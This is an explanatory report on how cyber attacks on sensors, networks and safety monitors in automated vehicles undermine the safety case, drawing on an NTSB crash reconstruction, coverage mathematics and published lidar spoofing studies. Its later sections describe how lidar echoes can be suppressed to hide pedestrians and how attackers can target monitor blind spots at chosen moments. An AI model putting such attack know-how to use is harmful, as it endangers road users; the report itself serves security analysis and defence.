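# Cyber attacks on perception and safety monitors in connected and autonomous vehicles, and what they do to the safety argument

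## How an automated vehicle senses, decides and is checked

In an automated vehicle, software does the driving for some or all of a journey. It turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects around the car, chooses a path, and controls the steering and brakes. Much of this software relies on machine learning, which engineers find very hard to verify, so designers often add a safety monitor, a separate and usually simpler subsystem that detects danger and overrides the driving software, for example by braking. The argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the road may then depend heavily on the monitor. A connected vehicle also exchanges messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment or its operator, which gives an attacker more ways to reach it. An attacker might make the car detect objects that are not there, hide objects that are, or tamper with the monitor.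 Any of these endangers people on the road and undermines the argument that the car is safe.

### From a stopped car to the brakes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed a crash in Philadelphia in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped in its lane and pushed it into a second stopped car, killing two people. The Ford was in a hands-free mode in which the software steers and controls the speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Neither the driver nor the software braked. Nobody had attacked the car, but its recorder saved the sensing software's output five times a second for the last two seconds, which makes the chain from sensor to brake unusually easy to follow.

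An automated vehicle may sense its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. A neural network (software trained on examples) finds and labels objects in the camera images. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It detects moving objects well but stationary ones poorly, because fixed structures such as overpasses and bridge abutments also reflect the waves. Lidar sends out laser pulses, and each returning pulse marks a point in space. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) treats that point as direct physical evidence of a clear line between the scanner and whatever reflected the pulse. The Mach-E had a camera and radar but no lidar.

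Detection groups the raw readings into candidate objects. Tracking links each candidate to one from the previous scan, gives it a lasting identifier and estimates its speed from the change in position. A new object therefore has a position before it has a reliable speed estimate. Fusion combines the different sensors' outputs. The result is a list of each object's position, speed and type, often with a confidence score.

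The remaining stages work from that list. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a modular design in which a prediction module forecasts where each object will go, a planning module produces a trajectory for the car, and a control module converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A localization module supplies the car's position. Other systems use a single network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or driving actions, so there may be no intermediate object list to inspect.

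In the Philadelphia crash, the problem was in the object list. Two seconds before impact, the list contained one vehicle, a moving car 71 metres ahead and well to the right that had just swerved round the obstruction. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the list was empty. At 0.4 seconds, the Elantra appeared as a stationary object 15 metres ahead, but its confidence score was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5.

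The distance a car needs to stop is roughly vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. For a car travelling at 62 mph, the NTSB calculated a stopping distance of 146 feet, or about 45 metres, assuming braking at 1 g and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up. At 72 mph, the same formula gives about 60 metres, or nearly two seconds of travel at that speed, so a detection at 15 metres was far too late for the car to stop in time, whatever the detection's confidence score.

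The investigators found no malfunction. Ford told them that it would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar emergency braking to detect a stationary car reliably enough to brake at night and at that speed. Its cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, according to the NTSB, or from 62 mph, according to *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a document from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. This is meant to prevent false alarms, because a sign or an overpass can look like a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Designers therefore have to trade overlooked hazards (present, but missing from the list) against false alarms (reported, but not there), and an attacker can make either error more likely.

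### What a safety monitor is

*Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) describes safety monitors as independent devices that control the vehicle's actions and take corrective action in case of danger, such as stopping it safely. The idea is older than automated cars. Jackson and colleagues report that the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747. In the general form of this design, known as Simplex, engineers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The simple controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of that region. For the car in Philadelphia, the edge was about 60 metres short of the Elantra. With this design, engineers need to verify only a small part of the system to a very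 high standard, provided that part catches the failures of the rest.

The industry also uses "monitor" in other senses, such as for the camera that checked where a Mach-E's driver was looking. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) mentions a "robot monitor" that the robotaxi company Zoox has for the overall health of the vehicle. The distinctions that matter under attack are between monitors of behaviour, monitors of perception quality and intrusion detectors.

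A behaviour monitor compares the car's motion with the obstacles around it. Automatic emergency braking, the familiar example, reads tracked objects and can command the brakes. On the Mach-E, both it and the cruise control drew on camera and radar, so the gap in the object list left both with nothing to brake for. Other behaviour monitors enforce a minimum distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a rule set from Mobileye, defines safe distances ahead and to the side. According to Jackson and colleagues, emergency braking can work with radar alone but may act too late to prevent a crash, whereas RSS relies on the car's full perception, which is complex and therefore hard to verify.

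*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) includes a case study of a distance rule. A car with a top speed of 120 km/h approaches another travelling at a steady 50 km/h. It can brake at 6 m/s² and must keep a gap of 10 metres. From top speed, the car closes about 32 metres of the gap while slowing to 50 km/h, so the brake command must come before the gap shrinks below about 42 metres. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the figure is about 103 metres. The rule therefore depends completely on the speed it receives. If perception keeps reporting the stopped vehicle as moving at 50 km/h, the monitor applies its rule correctly but commands the brakes at 42 metres, and the car hits the vehicle at close to 90 km/h.

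Some monitors rely less on the main driving software. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a research vehicle in Munich, with its own low-mounted lidar and its own authority over the brakes. The monitor takes the planned path from the main software and computes the strip of road that the car's body will sweep, as far ahead as the car needs to react and stop. It discards every lidar point outside that strip and groups the rest into objects. It then scores separately whether an object already occupies the danger zone and whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives and braking has become urgent. The output is a yes-or-no decision on hard braking, and strong evidence of either kind is enough for a yes. The evidence normally has to persist over several scans, so that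 one noisy reading does not stop the car, but an object that is very close and blocks enough of the path triggers the brake at once. Pan and colleagues tested the braking decisions only in simulation. The monitor also still depends on the main software for the planned path, so a false path would make it check the wrong strip of road.

By contrast, the monitor in *EvoEye* estimates the risk of a collision from the messages that the perception, prediction, planning and control modules produce. It learns to do this from simulated drives. In simulation, its median warning time was 2.8 to 4.2 seconds, depending on the scenario. It outputs a risk score, which another component has to act on.

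A perception monitor checks whether the car's list of detected objects is reliable. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several different neural networks each produce an object list and a function monitor compares the lists. If one network deviates too far from the others, the monitor has it excluded before fusion. An anomaly monitor checks whether the scene contains objects unlike anything in the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution. If it does, the car switches to a simpler method that groups lidar points and fits basic shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. In serious cases, the system can order a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. Monitors of this kind do not measure whether the gap ahead is long enough, and the function monitor would not flag an error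 if all the networks missed a stopped car, because their lists would still agree.

An intrusion detector monitors data traffic and does not observe the road. In many cars, components exchange messages over a shared line called the CAN bus (Controller Area Network). Kosari and colleagues list its weaknesses: every component receives every message, senders are not authenticated, content is not encrypted, and a flood of high-priority messages can keep other components off the line. The detector checks for unusual traffic, such as messages sent at the wrong rate or by a component that should not be sending them. It usually raises an alert. If it could also stop the car, an attacker could stop the car by triggering the detector.

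### What a connection adds, and where an attacker can act

Vehicles use fast, short-range vehicle-to-vehicle messages to broadcast their position and what they are doing to nearby cars. A stopped car that broadcast its position could appear on an approaching car's object list before any sensor had a line of sight to it, giving the approaching car early information that the Mach-E lacked. Roadside units send traffic conditions or the state of a traffic light. Remote updates let a manufacturer fix software and maps without a workshop visit. In the design from Aslam and colleagues, a person in a control centre can also change a vehicle's settings, trigger an emergency stop or drive it remotely.

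The drawback is that many cars come to depend on the same source. Kosari and colleagues warn that a compromised roadside system can become a single point of failure that misleads the vehicles around it. Cryptographic signatures help against impostors, but they verify only who sent a message, not whether its content is correct. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018), give the example of a properly authenticated traffic light that transmits the wrong colour. They also point out that the message format of the time allowed a pedestrian's declared length to be anything from 10 centimetres to 102 metres.

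Their catalogue follows data through perception, from the road object to the stored software. With the monitor added, the places where an attacker can act look like this:

| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker alters | Possible effect with a stopped car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Signs, markings or objects on the road | The camera software gives the stopped car the wrong label |
| The sensor signal | Light, laser pulses or radio waves on their way to the sensor | The stopped car drops out of the lidar data, or a phantom appears |
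| Sensor firmware and settings | The sensor's own software, calibration or orientation | The stopped car appears to be in the next lane |
| The in-vehicle network | Messages between components | A brake request never arrives, or a forged one does |
| The monitor's software | The monitor's rules and thresholds | The monitor brakes too late, or for nothing |
| Received messages | Reports from vehicles and roadside units, or remote updates | A false report competes with what the sensors measure |

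The attacks differ in the access they require. Someone can alter a road sign without touching the car, while swapping a camera for a doctored one requires the access a mechanic has. A malicious update needs no physical access and could reach many cars. The attacks also differ in which monitor could detect them. A doctored sign or a false laser echo produces regular traffic on the CAN bus, so an intrusion detector does not flag it. A perception monitor might catch the inconsistency if the attack affects one sensor or network more than another. If the attacker has changed the monitor's own thresholds, everything upstream of the monitor can be working properly.

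### Safety cases and the causes they cover

Road mileage alone is a poor way to show that a vehicle is safe. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate of 275 million miles of driving for 95% confidence that automated cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and any change to the code weakens the result. Engineers in many safety-critical industries therefore write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, take their definition from an industry specification: a "set of auditable claims, arguments, and evidence" that a system will meet its requirements. For the running example, a very small one might read:

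- Claim: the car will not strike a stopped vehicle in its lane at motorway speed.
- Argument: if the driving software fails to brake, a separate monitor brakes in time.
- Evidence: in track tests, engineers hid the stopped vehicle from the driving software and the monitor stopped the car every time.

Each step from evidence to claim needs its own justification, and a reason to doubt a step is called a defeater. An obvious defeater here is that nobody was interfering with the monitor during the tests.

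Engineers divide the causes of harm among three disciplines. Functional safety (ISO 26262) covers faults, such as a radar unit that fails on the road. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF, ISO 21448) covers components that work as designed but cannot cope with the situation, as in the Philadelphia crash. Cybersecurity covers failures that people cause on purpose. The planning module may receive the same empty object list whether the radar has broken, a working radar has discounted the stopped car because it is stationary, or an attacker has suppressed the car's echo.

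## The safety argument that rests on a monitor

Engineers can extend the small safety case for the stopped car to the whole vehicle using two estimates. The first is how often the driving software, or controller, would cause a crash if it drove alone. The second is the monitor's coverage, which is the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents. From these, they calculate an accident rate for the complete car.

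Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, set out this reasoning in order to criticise it. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. Engineers know how often the controller creates dangerous situations, meaning situations that end in a crash unless something intervenes.
2. They know the monitor's coverage.
3. The coverage they measured in tests holds in use.
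4. Whatever blinds the controller does not also blind the monitor.
5. The monitor in the car is the one they verified.
6. The monitor's interventions do little harm.

If all six hold, the conclusion follows by multiplication:

accident rate = dangerous-situation rate × (1 − coverage)

For example, if a controller creates one dangerous situation per million kilometres and its monitor has a coverage of 0.99, the vehicle will crash once per 100 million kilometres.

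### Why engineers want the argument to hold

The direct way to show that a car rarely crashes is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. If the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n reaches roughly 3/r. For human driving, with just over one death per 100 million miles, this gives the 275 million miles that Jackson and colleagues cite. A single death during the test raises the required mileage.

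Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, that demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's reliability by driving it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive that far, though larger fleets would need less time.

Better statistics help a little. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reworked the RAND question with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about the car and update it with the miles driven. In one comparison, the required distance was between 69 million and 275 million miles, depending on the method. When the claim was more demanding and some deaths occurred during the test, every method gave mileages the paper calls "prohibitively high". A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical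 Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), argues that assessors have to combine road results with evidence from design and verification.

A monitor lets engineers replace one very small crash rate with two numbers they can measure. By the 3/r rule, directly testing a target of one crash per 100 million kilometres takes about 300 million kilometres without a crash. With a monitor, the same target can be met if the controller allows at most one dangerous situation per million kilometres and the monitor catches 99% of them, a coverage of 0.99. Supporting these figures takes about 3 million kilometres without a dangerous situation and about 300 staged situations without a miss, most of which can be run in a simulator. Each result carries 95% confidence, so the combination carries somewhat less, but the required mileage falls by a factor of about 100.

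The argument also seems to hold after the software updates that weaken mileage evidence. If the monitor stays the same, its coverage figure appears to stay valid even when the manufacturer retrains the controller. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend considering monitors and point out that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants use them. Their project, TIGARS, was a British and Japanese study that used a converted golf cart for testing.

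Terrosi and colleagues nevertheless call the solution "illusory". Their objection concerns coverage (premises 2 and 3) and applies even without an attacker. The other four premises also have difficulties.

### Rates, separation and side effects

Premise 1 requires the rate at which the controller creates dangerous situations, but a perception network's test score does not provide that rate. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two claims that an earlier safety-case template leaves unconnected. The first is that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

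Their own template makes the connection by factoring the crash rate. For a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, engineers estimate how often the car is in that position, how often perception then misses the oncoming vehicle for long enough to matter, and how often a crash follows. "Long enough to matter" needs an exact definition, such as overlooking objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of the camera frames. The product of these three rates bounds that scenario's contribution to the crash rate, and the sum over all scenarios bounds the total. The template assumes that the rest of the system works as designed. It also takes its rates from ordinary operation, where perception errors would not be expected to cluster at the moment the car is about to turn.

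Premise 4, that whatever blinds the controller does not also blind the monitor, is easy to overstate. If the two fail independently and each fails once in 1,000 occasions, both fail together once in a million. Experiments with pairs of differently built programs found smaller gains. *TIGARS Topic Note 6* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, 2020) reports that adding a second program typically improved the failure rate by a factor of ten to a hundred, which in this example means a joint failure once in 10,000 to 100,000 occasions. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate teams make similar mistakes. The note advises engineers to measure the correlation between failures wherever they can and never to assume independence.

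How testers stage a dangerous situation can hide faults that blind both the driving software and the monitor. In the track tests for the stopped car, engineers hid the car only from the driving software, so nothing in the tests could blind the monitor too. In the Philadelphia crash, one gap in the object list blinded both cruise control and emergency braking.

The monitor's small size helps to support premise 5, that the monitor in the car is the one the engineers verified. Jackson and colleagues describe the monitor as part of a trusted base, the portion of the system that has to work for the car to be safe. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, whose verification took some 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Only a small component could be verified this way. The proof also applies only to the code that the engineers analysed,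 so the safety case has to show separately that nothing outside the trusted base can interfere with it. The security note in the TIGARS collection casts doubt on isolation as a way to achieve this, describing the "air gap" between safety systems and the outside world as often a myth. It also lists devices that arrive from a supplier already compromised among the risks to consider.

If premise 6 fails, the formula needs a second term, the rate of unnecessary interventions multiplied by the chance that one causes a crash. Terrosi and colleagues describe rear-end collisions after hard braking as frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore gives a monitor and the perception component it checks two joint scores, one for the safety gained and one for how well the car still carries out its journey.

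Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be simple enough to verify and also prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions without intervening when the car is driving safely. For example, if a lidar monitor filters out falling snow, engineers have another complicated algorithm to verify. Without the filter, the monitor either brakes for snow or uses a cruder rule that also discards real obstacles.

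### Coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor

A coverage of 0.99 looks like a property of the monitor, much as a top speed is a property of a car. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, showed why it is not. They analysed a general pair of components, a primary that does the work and a checker that looks for its errors. In the terms used for vehicles, their result is

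coverage = 1 − [Σ Q(x) L(x, y) m(x, y)] / [Σ Q(x) θ(x)]

Here x is a traffic situation and Q(x) is how often it occurs. L(x, y) is the probability that the controller responds to it with action y, and θ(x) is the probability that the response is dangerous. m(x, y) equals 1 if y is dangerous and the monitor misses it, and 0 otherwise. The numerator is therefore how often the controller takes a dangerous action that the monitor misses, and the denominator is how often it takes any dangerous action.

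Only m describes the monitor. The rest comes from the road and the controller, so a new controller or a new mix of traffic can change the coverage even if the monitor doesn't change. Popov and Strigini note that the new coverage could in principle be anywhere between 0 and 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but a test result is of little use for a changed system without some argument about how much the coverage could have changed.

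They also found an error that testers can easily make with an unchanged controller, which is to average coverage across categories of driving according to how much driving falls into each. The average should instead be weighted by how many of the controller's failures fall into each category. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of driving takes place in good conditions, where coverage is 0.99, and 10% on wet nights, where coverage is 0.80 and the controller fails 20 times as often per kilometre. Weighting by distance gives an overall coverage of 0.971. Weighting by failures gives 0.859, so the monitor misses about 14% of the dangerous situations rather than 3%. With other numbers, weighting by distance could make coverage look too low.

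Even fixing a bug in the controller can make the car less safe. If the monitor always caught the effects of the old bug, and the fix introduces a rarer bug that the monitor never catches, the car will crash more often although the controller fails less often.

### An experiment without an attacker

Terrosi and colleagues used a simulated car to look for the effect that Popov and Strigini had argued for mathematically. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and their controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. They saved the network at five stages of training as controllers C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It grouped lidar points into objects, estimated the objects' speed by comparing two consecutive scans, and braked when the gap ahead became too short for the car to stop. The controller used different sensors from the monitor,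 as good practice recommends.

Each controller attempted 2,400 scenarios, built from 150 trips through a simulated town, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lowest level, h0, had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level h1 doubled the pedestrians, h2 doubled the vehicles, and h3 doubled both.

The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor and recorded the controller's actions. If the trip ended in a crash, they replayed it exactly and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds, a window they chose to suit the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented in these replays. The researchers did not let the monitor brake earlier because a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

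Controller C2 had the second-lowest crash rate when driving alone, and C5, which had received more training, had the lowest. The table gives crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0: default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.1200 | 0.1247 |
| h1: more pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.1296 | 0.1472 |
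| h2: more vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.1725 | 0.2040 |
| h3: more of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.1924 | 0.2200 |

At level h2, without the monitor, the car crashed 26% less often with C5 than with C2. With the monitor active, it crashed 18% more often with C5 than with C2. The monitor was the same program in both cases and made every version of the car safer.

At the h2 rates, controller C2 would have caused 690 crashes per 1,000 kilometres without the monitor, which prevented about 517 of them and missed about 173. Controller C5 would have caused 510, of which the monitor prevented 306 and missed 204. If training had only removed situations that the monitor could handle, coverage would have fallen but the number of missed crashes would have stayed at 173. The rise to 204 means that C5 also got into more situations that the monitor handled badly.

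Bloomfield and colleagues observed a similar side effect in a classifier that sorts computer-network sessions into harmless traffic and attacks. Retraining raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99% on 170,603 test sessions, but the new version misclassified 784 sessions that the old one had classified correctly. They warn that retraining a camera network could similarly remove its ability to compensate for a weakness in the lidar, although they did not test this.

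In the simulated car, the product formula remained correct. Multiplying C5's crash rate by the share that the monitor missed *with C5* gives the rates in the last column. The error comes from reusing coverage measured with an earlier controller. An engineer who applied C2's coverage to C5 would have estimated 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels, which is 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

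Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect exists. Their car was immature and unrealistically dangerous, which let them count many crashes in a short time but means that its numbers do not apply to any real vehicle. The result does not show whether such "nasty surprises" are common or rare in real cars, so a safety argument should not rely on their being rare.

The evidence is also stronger for the drop in coverage than for the rise in crashes. Each controller made 600 trips at each traffic level and could crash at most once per trip. By a rough calculation, the drop in coverage at h2 is much too large to be chance, but the 18% rise in the car's crash rate is only about 1.6 standard errors, which would be weak evidence on its own. The car with C5 did worse at all four levels, which strengthens the case somewhat, though all four used the same trips.

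The experiment did not test premise 6, that interventions do little harm, because its design let the monitor prevent crashes but never cause one. The monitor's false-alarm rate at h2 was 0.008 or 0.009, depending on the controller. The simulator ran at ten steps per second, so if each step counts separately, as the definition of the rate suggests, the monitor raised a false alarm about every 11 to 13 seconds of safe driving on average. Nobody could use that monitor on a public road without making it less sensitive, which would probably lower its coverage.

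Developers therefore have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the machine learning. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more onerous than assessing each separately, and it removes much of the argument's appeal.

### How an attack differs from a fault

In the simulator, coverage fell by 0.15 although nobody was trying to reduce it. An attacker can try to reduce it by choosing the mix of faults. A coverage estimate should carry over from tests to use when that mix stays the same, as in Popov and Strigini's example of a computer exposed to cosmic rays. Testers can subject the computer to much stronger radiation than it will meet in service, with the same mix of particles striking the same places. Faults then arrive more often, but there is no reason to expect the checker to catch a different proportion of them, as long as the computer finishes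 dealing with one fault before the next arrives.

Suppose that dangerous situations come in two kinds. In 98% of them the monitor works well, with a coverage of 0.99. In the other 2% it works badly, with a coverage of 0.10. The average is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.972

The monitor therefore misses about 2.8% of dangerous situations in ordinary use. It misses 90% of those created by an attacker who can produce the difficult kind at will. Each of these is about 32 times as likely to end in a crash as the average dangerous situation.

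Relying on the average can also misdirect engineering effort. In the example, improving coverage of the easy kind from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the average to 0.981, and improving coverage of the difficult kind from 0.10 to 0.50 raises it to 0.980. The two improvements look nearly equal in a safety case that reports only the average. Against the attacker, the first has no effect, while the second cuts the share of attacks that end in a crash from 90% to 50%.

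"At will" is a strong assumption, because real attackers need access, equipment and some luck, and many attempts will fail. If attacks made up only a tenth of all dangerous situations, overall coverage would be about 0.885, and the average dangerous situation would be about four times as likely to end in a crash as before. The attacks would also increase the number of dangerous situations. Justifying a figure such as a tenth is a harder problem, since an attacker's intentions can't be estimated from a record of past failures.

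An attacker also has a good way to find the difficult 2%. According to the security note in the TIGARS collection, once a vehicle is on sale, an adversary can buy one, study it in detail and practise on it. The attacker needs to find only one of the monitor's blind spots, which engineers have to look for among a vast number of situations.

Timing matters too. An accidental sensor fault may occur on an empty road or in a car park, and at most moments of a journey it would do little harm, but an attacker can wait for a dangerous moment. The TIGARS note gives the example of false data that triggers the emergency brake at "opportune moments", such as when the car is in the middle of a junction. The scheme of Salay and colleagues bases the probability of a perception error during a left turn on ordinary driving, and that probability is of little use if an attacker can cause the error whenever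 a left turn begins.

Attacks can also last longer than random errors. A monitor that waits for several scans before acting relies on random errors ending within that time. If a lidar misses a stopped car in one scan out of ten and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. That calculation does not apply to an attacker who can suppress the car's echo for half a second. Altered software may stay in place for months, and a constant accident rate does not describe the affected vehicle during that time. Markov-type models, in which the vehicle moves between states such as "intact" and "compromised", can represent the change.

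An attack can endanger a whole fleet at once. A design flaw is also present in every car that runs the same software, but ordinary traffic triggers it in one car at a time. Suppose that each car in a fleet of 10,000 drives 50 kilometres a day and that a dangerous situation arises once per million kilometres. The fleet then experiences one every two days. A malicious update that created one in every car on the same morning would produce as many as 55 years of ordinary driving. The TIGARS note reports growing attention to attacks on the manufacturers' servers to which cars connect. The project's overview of assurance adds that even without crashes, a city could lose its mobility services all at once.

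Finally, attackers adapt. When engineers fix a weakness, an attacker may respond by finding another, which a natural hazard such as low sun cannot do. Security controls also weaken as attackers' tools improve, so an unchanged monitor may become easier to defeat over the life of the car. Years without a successful attack are therefore much weaker evidence about the next year than years without a mechanical failure.

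Ordinary safety engineering is still useful against attacks. The TIGARS analysis of the golf cart listed two possible causes of a missing camera image, a hardware failure and somebody tampering with the lens. Both lead to the same hazard, an unnecessary emergency stop, and the same measures help against both, including a cross-check with the lidar and a diagnostic for image quality. But estimates of how often the hardware will fail, and how often the cross-check will fail at the same time, do not apply to attacks.

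### Which premises each kind of attack undermines

| What the attacker does | Premise under attack | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Alters signs or objects, or sends false road messages, so that the controller makes dangerous decisions | 1: the known rate of dangerous situations | The rate from ordinary driving leaves out the situations that the attacker adds |
| Corrupts the test data, records or tools behind the coverage estimate | 2: the known coverage | The published figure is wrong from the start |
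| Creates situations that the monitor handles badly | 3: tested coverage holds in use | The average from tests no longer describes what the monitor faces |
| Falsifies a signal that the controller and monitor both use | 4: separate blindness | One action defeats both |
| Changes the monitor's software or thresholds, or blocks its brake commands | 5: the verified monitor is the one in the car | The proof and test results describe a different system |
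| Produces phantom obstacles or false brake requests | 6: interventions do little harm | The monitor, or its access to the brakes, becomes a cause of crashes |

One attack can undermine several premises, and the effects multiply. Suppose an attacker suppresses lidar echoes on a car whose controller and monitor both depend on lidar. The controller overlooks more vehicles, so dangerous situations become more frequent, and the monitor misses a larger share of them. If the attack doubles the rate of dangerous situations and reduces the monitor's coverage from 0.99 to 0.90, the accident rate rises by a factor of 20.

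## Attacks that falsify what the vehicle perceives

Premise 1 rests on a rate from ordinary driving, which leaves out the dangerous situations an attacker creates. The attacker can do this by deceiving a sensor from outside the car or by planting malware between the sensor and the perception software.

### Four effects on the object list

If an attack removes an object, such as a stopped car or a pedestrian on a crossing, from the list of detected objects, the planner treats the occupied road as free. The car then holds its speed or accelerates and hits the object.

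An invented object is an entry in the vehicle's object list that matches nothing on the road. The planner brakes or swerves in response, and the danger comes mostly from other traffic. If two cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it travels while its driver reacts, which is 25 metres at 60 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Swerving can cause a side collision, and an invented object that stays on the list can leave the car stopped in a live lane. In a connected car, a false message from another vehicle could add the same kind of entry.

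An attack can also leave an object on the list but give it the wrong position or speed. Suppose a planner aims to stop 7 metres behind a stationary car, but the list shows it 10 metres too far away. Braking gently at 3 m/s², the automated car hits it at about 15 km/h. If the error is sideways, the stationary car may appear to be in the next lane, and the planner may not brake at all. A false speed can be worse. In the earlier example of a distance rule, reporting a stopped vehicle as moving at 50 km/h delayed the braking by about 60 metres.

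A delayed object reaches the list with correct data but too late. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If a pedestrian appears on the list at 20 metres and the brakes take half a second to respond, the car is still doing nearly 40 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. An attacker therefore needs to keep the pedestrian off the list only until the car is too close to stop.

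### Lidar attacks, from the laboratory to the road

A lidar calculates distance from the time its light takes to return, so it calculates a false distance when an attacker's light arrives at a plausible moment. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how early experimenters relayed a lidar's own pulses to add false points, and how later experimenters controlled where the points appeared.

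Adding false points to a LiDAR scan does not always make the perception software detect a false object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes feeding recorded attack data into the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. None of the untailored attempts produced an obstacle. A real car about 7 metres away returned far more points, spread over a much wider angle, than the attacker's laser could produce.

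In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) instead removed real objects from the lidar data by exploiting two normal features of lidar processing. A spinning lidar usually keeps only the strongest echo from each direction. The sensor or the driving software also discards points that seem very close to the sensor, where reflections are unreliable. A strong false echo that seems to come from inside that zone displaces the real one, and the filter then discards it, which leaves a hole in the data.

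Indoors, at 2.5 metres, the attack cleared the points from a 45-degree sector. It also worked outdoors at up to 10 metres, but less well at longer distances and in daylight. In the test on a moving car, the researchers drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. The attack's success rate was 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points and 83.6% for removing all of them. No driving software controlled the car, so the test covered only the effect on the sensor data.

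Cao and colleagues tested how the Apollo driving software would respond to the attack by altering lidar data in a simulator, with the car travelling at up to 32 km/h. They assumed that every point in the attacked sector disappeared. The simulated car accelerated towards a pedestrian or a stationary car when it should have slowed down. It could crash even when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the drive, because the obstacle reappeared too late.

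Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested removal attacks at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their results, presented in February 2025, describe a roadside device that could follow the lidar on an approaching car from about 110 metres away. A person drove the car along a private test road at 10 to 60 km/h, while a pedestrian stood 2 metres outside the lane. The researchers made four runs at each speed and recorded whether detection software found the pedestrian.

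The tests used two recent lidars. One, the Hesai AT128, has pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether returning light matches the pulses the lidar sent. The table gives attack success at 60 km/h and, for comparison, how often the detector found the pedestrian with no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success | Hesai AT128: detected without attack |
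|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The study's headline result, an attack success rate of at least 96% until the car is 20 metres away, comes from the Livox lidar. The comparison is convincing for this lidar because, without an attack, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres. Twenty metres is also roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

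The Hesai figures are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the attack may have caused none of the misses behind a 50% success rate. Within 10 metres, the detector seems to have done better under attack than without one, which suggests that the two columns are not strictly comparable.

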